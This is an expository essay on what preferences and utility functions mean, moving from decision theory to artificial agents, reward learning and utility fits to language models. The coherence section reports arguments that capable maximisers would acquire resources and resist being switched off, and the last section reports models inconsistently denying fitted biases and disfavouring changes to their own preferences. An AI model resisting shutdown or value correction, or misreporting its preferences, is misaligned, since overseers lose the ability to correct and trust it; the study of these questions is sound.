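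The same reasoning applies to utilities and credences, because these models assign them to the same detailed outcomes or to the states that lead to them. Thoma therefore recommends a behavioural reading of the whole theory. Her reading is much milder than Gul and Pesendorfer's, because she denies only that "preference" in decision theory refers to a desire. She still thinks that people have desires, that desires explain actions, and that observers should try to discover them.

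### What mentalists can reply

A mentalist can reply that consistent choices need explaining. If someone always balances five considerations in the same way, she must be weighing them somehow, and the result of that weighing can be called a preference. Thoma answers that people may have learned or evolved consistent habits because inconsistent agents are easy to exploit. She allows that the brain may do some unconscious weighing, but sees no reason to suppose that the weighing first produces an attitude, when it could produce the choice directly.

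This is partly a question for psychologists. Thoma grants that in some theories of decision-making, people assess each option overall before choosing. In decision field theory, by contrast, a person attends to one feature of an option at a time and adds up the results until the total passes a threshold. A mentalist could reply that the running total is a sort of evaluation, but it covers only the features the person happened to notice, so it is not an attitude to the fully described outcome.

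A mentalist could also hold that people can have attitudes without forming them. Most people believe that the Nile is longer than a bus, though few have ever thought about it. Perhaps the half-asleep coffee drinker prefers coffee on a morning without a meeting in the same way. She would then have all 2,016 preferences without any mental effort. But a preference of this kind may be no more than the fact that she would choose the coffee, together with her attitudes to taste and calm, and Thoma already accepts all of that.

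The example of the woman who never goes for her run makes a better case for mentalism. Her preference for the run explains why she is annoyed with herself, although, as Thoma points out, it does not explain why she stays in bed. A liking for exercise alone would not explain her annoyance, since many people like exercise, like sleep more, and stay in bed without regret. Unlike them, this woman judges that the run would be better overall, which is what Hausman means by a preference. An observer therefore needs total evaluations as well as coarse-grained desires to describe weakness of will. It does not follow that everyone who chooses consistently has such an evaluation for each pair of options.

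Other objections concern preferences that nobody could express in a choice. At Lorini's crossroad, vehicle 1 can choose to continue or to stop, but it cannot choose "I continue and the other vehicle stops", because it does not control the other vehicle. Game theory nevertheless requires each player to rank such outcomes. According to Moscati, Ran Spiegler and Andrew Caplin raised this kind of difficulty against Gul and Pesendorfer, whose 2001 model of temptation includes preferences between situations that the decision maker cannot choose. A behaviourist can appeal to what the player would pick if offered whole outcomes. But since nobody will ever make that offer, the natural way to support a claim about what the player would pick is to ask what it wants.

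Moscati complains that Thoma considers the benefits of ignoring the psychology behind choices but says little about the drawbacks. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is a good example of what economists might lose. In their theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Psychological findings helped Kahneman and Tversky develop this account. Thoma accepts that studying the psychology behind choices may be worthwhile when people systematically violate the standard theory. Moscati thinks this concession leaves economists with the original question of when psychology is worth using.

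Thoma's way of describing options also requires the observer to know what the agent believes, and perhaps what motivates it. Her behavioural preferences may therefore depend on more psychology than she admits. But this would not show that people have attitudes to fine-grained outcomes, so it would not refute her main argument.

### Describing people and advising them

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading of the theory is better for describing people, but that advice about how to choose requires the behaviouristic one. His distinction differs slightly from Thoma's. He calls a reading behaviouristic if it takes credences and utilities merely to represent an agent's preferences, which leaves open whether the preferences themselves are mental.

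Someone who wants to describe and explain choices has reason to favour mentalism. If the courier's utilities only summarise its preferences, then citing them to explain its choice of route adds little to the observation that it tends to prefer such routes.

The cautious courier shows one reason why advice is different. It wants delivery tomorrow with a strength of 0.49, on a scale where no delivery is 0 and delivery today is 1, but it values gambles by averaging the square roots of these strengths. Suppose the dispatcher offers it a choice between certain delivery tomorrow and a 0.6 chance of delivery today, with no delivery otherwise.

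| What "utility" means | Utility of tomorrow | Expected utility of the gamble | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of desire | 0.49 | 0.6 | Take the gamble |
| A representation of the courier's preferences | 0.7 | 0.6 | Choose tomorrow |

The courier prefers tomorrow to the gamble, and its preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An adviser who thinks that rational agents obey those axioms therefore cannot criticise the courier on those grounds. To recommend the gamble, the adviser would need a separate argument that agents ought to maximise their average strength of desire, and no representation theorem provides one.

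But advice based only on preferences can give little guidance. José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* considers the objection that a theory on which choice reveals preference cannot restrict what people do in novel situations. Suppose the dispatcher lets the courier leave parcels with a neighbour for the first time. The courier's past choices don't settle how this compares with delivery tomorrow, so either choice will be consistent with them and will count as its preference. To get any help, the courier has to ask itself how much it wants the customer to receive the parcel in person. The behaviouristic reading makes it easier to justify the rule of maximising expected utility, but anyone who applies the rule to something new still has to consult her desires.

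### Dispositions with different causes

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, treats preferences as dispositions, like the solubility of salt, rather than as mental states or summaries of choice. Salt is soluble because something about it makes it dissolve in water, and people knew this long before chemists could explain it. Likewise, an agent has a preference if something about the agent makes it choose in a certain way under certain circumstances. Those circumstances include the agent's beliefs, so a preference is not just behaviour.

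The causes can vary even within one person. In Guala's example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he had a gut feeling of disgust. The second time, his stomach did not react, but he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it. The third time, he avoided it from habit. Economists can say that Tony preferred not to eat pepperoni pizza on all three occasions, although a psychologist would give three different explanations.

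Tony's aversion is at least psychological each time. Guala's other cases are meant to show that a preference need not be. Take three rankings of the options X, Y and Z:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Ranking 2 | Z | X | Y |
| Ranking 3 | Y | Z | X |

Suppose there are three rankings of X, Y and Z, with X above Y in two of them, Y above Z in two, and Z above X in two. If the options are cars ranked by comfort, speed and price, a buyer who always picks the car that ranks higher on more of these criteria will have circular preferences, because she uses a shortcut to save mental effort. Now suppose the options are candidates for a university post and each ranking belongs to one member of a hiring committee. If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, its preferences will be circular in the same way, but no one has taken a shortcut. The buyer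 might fix her preferences by thinking harder about how much comfort matters to her, whereas the committee needs a different voting rule.

Economists and biologists apply the theory to many agents besides individual people. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water behave in line with a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. A family may split its holidays equally between the mountains and the sea because one partner likes mountains and the other likes the sea, so neither partner holds the family's preference for an equal split. Guala would explain the preferences of committees with sociology, those of robots with engineering, and those of humans with psychology.

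A functionalist would expect this variety of causes, because functionalism was designed to allow for minds made of different materials, and can say that committees and crabs have mental states too. Guala answers that calling them mental would be useful only if a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots, and he thinks such a science unlikely. Both sides agree that preferences are real and help to explain behaviour. Guala admits that the remaining dispute is partly about the word "mental", but it also has a practical side. Many economists who resist mentalism do so because they do not want human psychology to limit where they can apply the theory, and functionalism would not impose that limit.

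Erik Angner avoids choosing between the two readings in another way. In *What Preferences Really Are* he argues that economists neither use Hausman's conception of preference nor ought to. Moscati agrees, and reports Angner's observation that economists' work shows little sign of exhaustive evaluations. The preferences they write about seem closer to Hume's simple desires. Angner thinks the deeper mistake is to look for an explicit definition at all.

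A term can be useful without an explicit definition. Geometers state axioms about points and lines without saying what either is made of, and anything that satisfies the axioms counts as points and lines. Angner credits Hausman with describing a useful model of the theory of preference. In logic, a model is an interpretation that makes a theory true. If that is what Angner means, then a thoughtful person's overall judgements are one thing that can satisfy the axioms of preference theory, and there may be others.

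The table omits Angner and Okasha because Angner gives no definition that would settle individual cases and Okasha's answer depends on the purpose. Some entries extend a view to cases its authors may not have considered.

| | A habit | A deliberate choice | An animal | A firm | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer | A preference, if the agent would choose this way again | A preference, whatever the reasoning | A preference, if its choices fit one | A preference, if its choices fit one | Choices |
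| Hausman | No preference, unless the agent has compared the options | A preference, namely the agent's overall judgement | No preference, unless it can make such judgements | No preference, unless it can make such judgements | Choices, beliefs and the agent's own reports |
| Dietrich and List | A mental state, if the best explanation includes one | A mental state | A mental state, as with the hungry cat | A mental state, if the firm counts as an agent | Anything that separates rival explanations, including reports and sometimes brain data |
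| Thoma | A pattern of choice, often explained by a simple desire | A pattern of choice, perhaps with a detailed attitude behind it | A pattern of choice | A pattern of choice | Choices, and what the agent believes about its options |
| Guala | A disposition with a psychological cause | A disposition with a different psychological cause | A disposition whose cause may be biological | A disposition whose cause may be the firm's rules | Choices and beliefs, plus whatever science studies the cause |

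## What a utility function says about an artificial agent

On Guala's view, engineering explains why a robot has the preferences it has. But an engineer who opens two courier programs with the same preferences may find a utility function in the code of one and nothing of the kind in the other. Researchers use "utility function", or just "utility", for at least four things:

| | What it is | How to find it |
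|---|---|---|
| Computed utility | A function that the program calculates and maximises when it chooses | Read the program |
| Training reward | Scores that engineers use to adjust the program while it learns | Read the training code |
| Fitted utility | Numbers that an observer derives from the program's choices | Record the choices and fit numbers to them |
| Inner desire | A state that works together with the program's beliefs to cause its choices | Change the state and see which choices change |

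Suppose engineers train a courier program by giving it a point for every same-day delivery. The points change the program's settings during training, but the finished program may run without receiving or calculating any. If every customer in training had a green door, the program may have learned to drive to green doors. An observer who sees it serve only customers with green doors will assign it the same utilities as a program that cares about deliveries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers typically describe such failures as a mismatch between the utility function the program learned and the one people intended. This description assumes that the program has a utility function of its own, which the training reward can't establish.

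A comment on the online post *agi will have learnt utility functions* compares a utility function to a map that observers draw of an agent's behaviour, and the reward signal to part of the territory. The comparison holds for utility functions fitted to behaviour, but some programs also calculate utilities themselves.

### Two programs that make the same choices

Suppose two courier programs receive one of three weather forecasts each morning. As before, taking the mountain road is faster but fails if the pass is closed.

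| Forecast | Chance that the pass is open | Road both programs take |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.3 | Valley |
| Mixed | 0.7 | Mountain |
| Dry | 0.9 | Mountain |

One program is a lookup table that stores only the first and last columns. The other is a planner, which stores a map, the chances, and utilities of 1 for today, 0.6 for tomorrow and 0 for never. Each morning it calculates the expected utility of both roads and takes the better one. Only the planner has a computed utility, but an observer who sees just the choices will fit the same utilities to both programs, with a value for tomorrow between 0.3 and 0.7.

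Some changes to the environment would tell the programs apart:

| Change | Lookup table | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wet days become more common | Same road for each forecast | Same road for each forecast |
| A snowplough keeps the pass open on 80 per cent of wet days | Still takes the valley on wet days | Takes the mountain on wet days |
| A new bridge allows same-day delivery through the valley | Still takes the mountain on mixed and dry days | Always takes the valley |

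More rain doesn't help distinguish a planner from a lookup table, because it changes how often each forecast occurs without changing what either road leads to. The other two changes alter the effects of the program's actions, but a planner responds to them only if it learns about them. A planner with an old map could therefore easily look like a lookup table.

A longer lookup table could have a line each for the snowplough and the bridge. But it would need more than a billion lines to cover every combination of 30 such circumstances, each present or absent. A program that copes with many changes its engineers did not foresee is therefore probably not using a table, although its behaviour alone doesn't prove this.

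### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Let a history be a complete record of what a program observes and does. Any program that always acts the same way after the same history so far maximises the expected value of some utility function over complete histories. The proof is short:

1. Call the program's rule for choosing actions π.
2. Give a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.
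3. Following π then produces a history with a utility of 1, whatever the world does, so π has an expected utility of 1.
4. No history has a higher utility, so no other rule has a higher expected utility.

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses a similar function that gives one point for each action π would take. That function can give a higher score for departing from π if a program's actions can end the history early. Suppose a courier's rule is to deliver its parcel and switch itself off, which earns one point. If it first circled the block, which earns nothing, its rule might then require it to drive back and deliver, which earns two. Scoring the whole history at once avoids this problem.

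The proof works equally well for a courier that drives in circles all day. But we can't use the resulting utility function to predict anything, because we need to know everything the courier would do before we can write the function down.

Restricting the domain of the utility function changes this. Suppose utility may depend only on whether the parcel arrives today, tomorrow or never, and consider a courier that takes the valley on wet days, the mountain on mixed days and the valley on dry days. The mountain road's expected utility is

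p · u(today) + (1 − p) · u(never)

where p is the chance that the pass is open. As p rises, this number rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. It therefore can't be higher than u(tomorrow) when p is 0.7 unless it is also higher when p is either 0.3 or 0.9. The only utilities that fit this courier's choices give all three outcomes the same value, and those utilities would fit any other choices too. So a utility function over outcomes can fail to fit, and when one does fit, we can use it to predict what the program will do when a new bridge opens.

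Whether a utility function fits an artificial agent's choices still depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, as it does with people's choices of drinks. If the outcomes include how dusty the van gets, we can explain the odd courier as one that avoids dust on dry days.

### What a sum of rewards can express

In reinforcement learning, the usual method for training programs by trial and error, a program receives a numerical reward after each step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

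G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can express every goal. This is trivially true if a goal is just a pattern of behaviour, which can be described by a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the example of a reward of +1 for the action the desired policy would take and −1 for any other.

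*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) instead treats a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories. A reward that depends only on the current step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, this means that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ, whatever happens in that step.

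A courier that wants to deliver at least one parcel violates the fifth condition. If its first attempt fails, it cares whether the second succeeds, but if the first succeeds, the second makes no difference. No fixed reward per delivery can express this. The engineers can solve this by letting the program observe whether it has already delivered a parcel and rewarding only the first delivery. A courier that can't rank some options against each other is harder to accommodate, since it violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals with options that the agent can't compare.

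A further assumption links preferences over finite histories to preferences over policies. Suppose one courier spends two days repairing its van and then delivers two parcels a day, while another delivers one a day from the start. The second is ahead after three days, they are level after four, and the first is ahead from the fifth day on. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the 2022 proof allows such comparisons to go back and forth for a long time, provided that one policy eventually becomes permanently preferable. An owner who plans to sell both couriers on the third day would want a different rule. The 2026 paper treats the link between rewards and preferences as a choice, with many more options once rewards can depend on more than the current step. It leaves a full exploration of these options to future work.

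### Arguments from coherence

Some writers on AI safety have used the axioms of expected utility to predict what very capable programs will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. An agent that violates the axioms will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. We should expect a program much cleverer than us to avoid such losses, or at least any we could notice, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people add that such maximisers are dangerous, since nearly any goal gives a program reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.

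Shah accepts that capable programs will look like expected utility maximisers but denies that they must therefore pursue goals. Every program maximises some utility function over histories. Even a robot that only twitches does so, and it has no use for resources. The axioms add little if the world is deterministic, because most of them concern lotteries. Without lotteries they require only a transitive ranking, and an observer can always rank the history a program produces at the top. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complicated than he suggests. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

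Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals. A courier that mostly cares about deliveries but sometimes swaps parcels in a circle, paying a fee each time, does badly by its own standards. It has a reason to stop, because it would then deliver more. But this only works for a courier that already cares about deliveries, because one that likes swapping parcels in circles has nothing to correct.

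Other defenders of the original argument answer that training would eliminate a liking for circles. If engineers reward results, programs that waste time get less reward, and training changes them. I think this is right about programs trained this way, but it relies on a fact about training that no coherence theorem establishes. Anyone who predicts that future programs will pursue goals therefore has to defend both the claim that training makes programs care about outcomes and the claim that such programs behave dangerously.

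*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. To describe the twitching robot as a utility maximiser, we have to list its twitches, so the utility function is as long as the behaviour it describes. The planner's utility function is only three numbers, which, together with a map, predict its route in many situations. Saying that a program maximises some *simple* utility function is therefore a substantial claim. The coherence arguments don't establish this claim either, because an agent can avoid every dominated strategy and still have a very complicated utility function.

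In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski accepts that a coherent agent has expected utilities, but denies that they must come from a function that calculates the value of each complete world. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button at least once, however far in the future. No calculation can establish that a world in which nobody has pressed it yet is a bad one, because someone may still press it. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can still assign a desirability to the proposition "someone presses the button one day" and keep this consistent with its other attitudes. If Demski is right, an observer could fit utilities to a coherent program even if the program doesn't calculate a utility for each world.

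In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (EJT) argues that no theorem shows that agents must either be representable as expected utility maximisers or risk following dominated strategies. The case for such a theorem is weakest on completeness. The courier described earlier doesn't rank delivery tomorrow against any gamble whose chance of delivery today is between 0.6 and 0.8. It could swap a 0.72 chance of delivery today for delivery tomorrow, and then swap that for a 0.70 chance of delivery today. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers that the courier can avoid this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap. This rule requires the courier to remember the options it has turned down, but not to complete its ranking.

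In the discussion of *there are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic calls the title plainly wrong and says that Thornley would need stronger arguments against completeness and against other ways of deriving such results. Others use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any proof that an agent which avoids some kind of self-inflicted loss has some kind of consistency. The dispute is partly about what the term means, but the courier with the gap is a real counterexample to the strict claim if we consider its preferences over outcomes. Shah's construction gives even this courier a utility function over whole histories.

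### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Engineers sometimes want a program to learn its goal by watching people, because it is hard to write down a reward that captures everything they care about. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and a model of its environment, and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, since every policy then earns the same. Early algorithms chose the reward under which the observed policy beat other policies by the widest margin, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). This rule selects a reward but doesn't show that the agent has it.

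Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible after an observer has collected unlimited data of various kinds. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

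γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a courier drives from the depot to a summit and then to the customer, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 0.5 at the summit and 0 everywhere else.

| | Depot to summit | Summit to customer | Return from the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Shaped reward | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 |

The shaped reward makes the courier look as though it likes reaching the summit. But the courier loses by leaving whatever it gained by arriving, so the same routes are best under the shaped and original rewards. We can therefore use either reward to choose a route, but the difference matters if we want to know what the courier enjoys along the way.

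The amount of ambiguity depends on the type of data:

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any reward with the same best actions |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, positive rescaling, and rewards for steps that can never be reached |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible parts of runs | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

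Surprisingly, someone who makes mistakes can reveal more than someone who never does. A common model assumes that a person who compares two runs with returns G₁ and G₂ picks the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and she picks the better run 73 per cent of the time, the returns differ by 1. If she picks it 88 per cent of the time, they differ by 2. Someone who always picked the better run would reveal only their order. But this method requires her mistakes to follow the formula exactly, and the experiments on preference reversals suggest that people's mistakes are often systematic instead.

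Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward learned in one environment can be useless in another. Suppose a courier always faces a 0.7 chance that the pass is open. Its true reward for taking the mountain road is 1 if the pass is open and 0 if it is closed, and its reward for taking the valley road is 0.6. A rival reward function gives the mountain road 0.4 if the pass is open and 1.4 if it is closed.

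| Chance that the pass is open | True expected reward for the mountain | Rival expected reward for the mountain | Reward for the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.5 | 0.6 |

At 0.7 the same road is best under both rewards, so no amount of watching the courier can distinguish them. If the council then clears the pass more often, a program that learned the rival reward will take the valley, while the original courier takes the mountain. The general theorem implies that wherever the effects of actions differ between the two environments, any action could be best under the learned reward. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after the action. An observer could also rule out this particular rival by watching the courier under several forecasts, provided that an open pass is worth the same to the courier under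 each. As with state-dependent utility, the courier's choices can't show whether this condition holds.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns that a reward fitted to an agent's behaviour may not adequately describe the agent's preferences if they don't have the structure that a sum of rewards requires.

### When the agent may be irrational

So far the observer has assumed that the agent pursues its reward well, or at least makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

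Any reward then fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and follow the policy regardless. Here are three ways to explain our courier's routes:

| Planner | Reward | Why the routes come out the same |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed routes whatever the reward is | 0 for every action | The planner contains all the routes |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for any other | The reward contains all the routes |
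| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for any other | The planner reverses a reversed reward |

Looking for the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice among the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the routes can also generate them, with a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the list of routes itself. Each of the three pairs adds only a line or two to that list, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

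They argue that a reasonable account of a human being is much longer than the empty explanations. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to include this bias, its strength, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of people's behaviour does not contain this information in any obvious form. Choosing the simplest explanation will therefore favour the empty ones over the reasonable one.

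Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward together explain the courier's routes, so does the pair in which both are reversed, and reversing them takes very little extra code. For predicting the courier, I think the difference is only one of notation, like the choice between writing a program that maximises utility and one that minimises cost. But the difference matters if we build an assistant that takes the courier's inferred reward and pursues it competently, because with the reversed reward it would try to stop parcels from arriving.

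This ambiguity can remain even after the observer has watched the agent in every possible environment, unlike the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe. But the argument has two weaknesses. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the reasonable explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that reasonable explanations are complex, and they support this with informal arguments rather than a proof.

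Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer goals from behaviour. People do this constantly and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a program needs some of them too. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah discussed an attempt he and three colleagues had made to learn people's biases and goals together, instead of assuming the biases. One approach of this kind starts with a planner that is rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts it to fit what a biased agent does. This starting point is a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which the agent is nearly rational.

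### Tests of adaptation and goal-directedness

A good fit proves little, so we need other evidence that a program pursues a goal. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022 that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The planner passes this test because it changes roads when a new bridge opens. The lookup table and the twitching robot fail it, although both maximise a utility function over histories.

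The test can also help identify a goal. If the planner changes its route when a road no longer leads to the customer, but not when the road gets bumpier, its goal probably concerns delivery and not comfort. However, the result depends on what we include in the system. If a dispatcher rewrites the lookup table whenever the roads change, the table and the dispatcher together adapt as the planner does. A trained program that can't adapt by itself may also do so if its engineers keep training it.

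Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. This is good evidence that such agents have something like beliefs. We learn less about their desires, because the agents in the proof receive their goals as instructions.

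Other researchers measure how much we gain by describing a system in terms of goals. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour, how likely it is to be an agent rather than a device. They describe an agent by the function it optimises, and a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure based on how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal.

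Suppose a courier chooses between two roads and, without assuming a goal, we give each a probability of 0.5. If assuming that it wants to deliver quickly raises the probability we give the road it takes to 0.9, our prediction improves by log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits out of a possible 1. If the courier chooses at random, no assumed goal improves our predictions on average. The measure is informative only if we restrict the goals we consider, because any predictable courier can get a perfect score if "taking exactly these roads" counts as a goal.

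The planner and the lookup table get the same score on the original three forecasts because they take the same roads. After the bridge opens, the planner's score for fast delivery stays high and the lookup table's score falls. Measures of this kind therefore depend on the environments in which we watch a program, and we can't tell from a high score in familiar ones how the program works inside.

An engineer can look for an inner desire by changing part of the program and seeing which choices change. If she raises the planner's stored utility for tomorrow from 0.6 to 0.8, the planner switches to the valley on mixed days, when the pass has a 0.7 chance of being open. It also becomes more cautious on roads it has never seen, because the same number affects every calculation. She can produce the same switch in the lookup table by rewriting the line for mixed days, but no other choice will change.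 A functionalist would call the planner's number a desire because it combines with the planner's beliefs about the roads to determine what the planner does. The planner's engineers knew where to find that number because they had put it there. In a program that learned its behaviour through training, they would first have to discover whether any state plays this role.

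## Fitting utilities to the choices of language models

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. Its engineers never stored utilities in it, so they cannot look them up. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

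### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented a model with two outcomes at a time, as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, because "no preference" is not an allowed answer. A model's replies are partly random, so they usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options. The data for each pair are the frequency with which the model chose each option, such as 76 per cent for the kayak.

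A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues first asked about a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then asked about more pairs, choosing outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few questions, and fitted the utilities again.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). On each occasion, the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, and the probability of choosing x over y is

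P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 yields a value below z. If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, we divide 1 by √2 to get 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76.

| Difference between means | Both spreads | Probability of choosing the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
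| 0 | Any | 0.50 |

The first and third rows show that doubling every mean and spread changes nothing, so these utilities, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, have an arbitrary unit and zero. An observer can learn from the frequencies how far apart two outcomes are in utility, as with the noisy comparisons in inverse reinforcement learning, if the answers vary as the formula assumes.

### What the fitted utilities predict

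Any set of answers, even random ones, has some best-fitting utilities, so Mazeika and colleagues tested theirs on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted which outcome in a pair a model would choose more often, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Its 28 fits predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

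The largest models in the 2025 study also had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, a quarter of triples would be circular, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues then included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. In more capable models, the utility they fitted to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when one option was a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and the others were victories by particular candidates.

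Their most widely applicable method calculates exchange rates between goods. They fitted a curve U(N) = a · ln(N) + b to the utilities of different quantities N of each good. If two curves both have a = 1 and one lies 2.3 higher, one unit of the higher good is worth ten of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan at roughly ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly. GPT-4o also chose between 1,000 dollars now and other sums up to five years later, in a format resembling a price list. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's choices often do. Larger models also tended to assign lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had drastically reversed.

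Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". One difficulty is that their procedure also produces utilities for characters. When they told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Without such an instruction, the utilities might belong to the model or to a character that it plays by default, and they would predict its choices in held-out pairs equally well in either case.

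Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to calculate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes' utilities were nearly as accurate as those fitted directly to choices. The internal activity therefore carries information about the ranking, though it may not cause the choices.

### Order, wording and indifference

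When two outcomes have similar utilities, a model often picks the same letter whichever outcome the letter stands for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders of the outcomes, so a model that always answers A counts as choosing each outcome half the time. Averaging made the utilities much better at predicting choices on held-out pairs. They concluded that a model that always picks one letter is expressing indifference, since a forced choice allows no other way to express it.

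In their example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the options were a car and 3,000 dollars. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the sum was 1,000 dollars.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) provide some support for this reading in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, and in one test the two portfolios were identical. For each such pair, GPT-4o gave on average over 99 per cent of its answers to one letter, while Llama 3.1 (8B) split about 58 to 42. So a model with no reason to favour either option will often pick the same letter every time. When the options differ, a model that picks the same letter every time may still have a preference, because the effect of position might outweigh a weak one.

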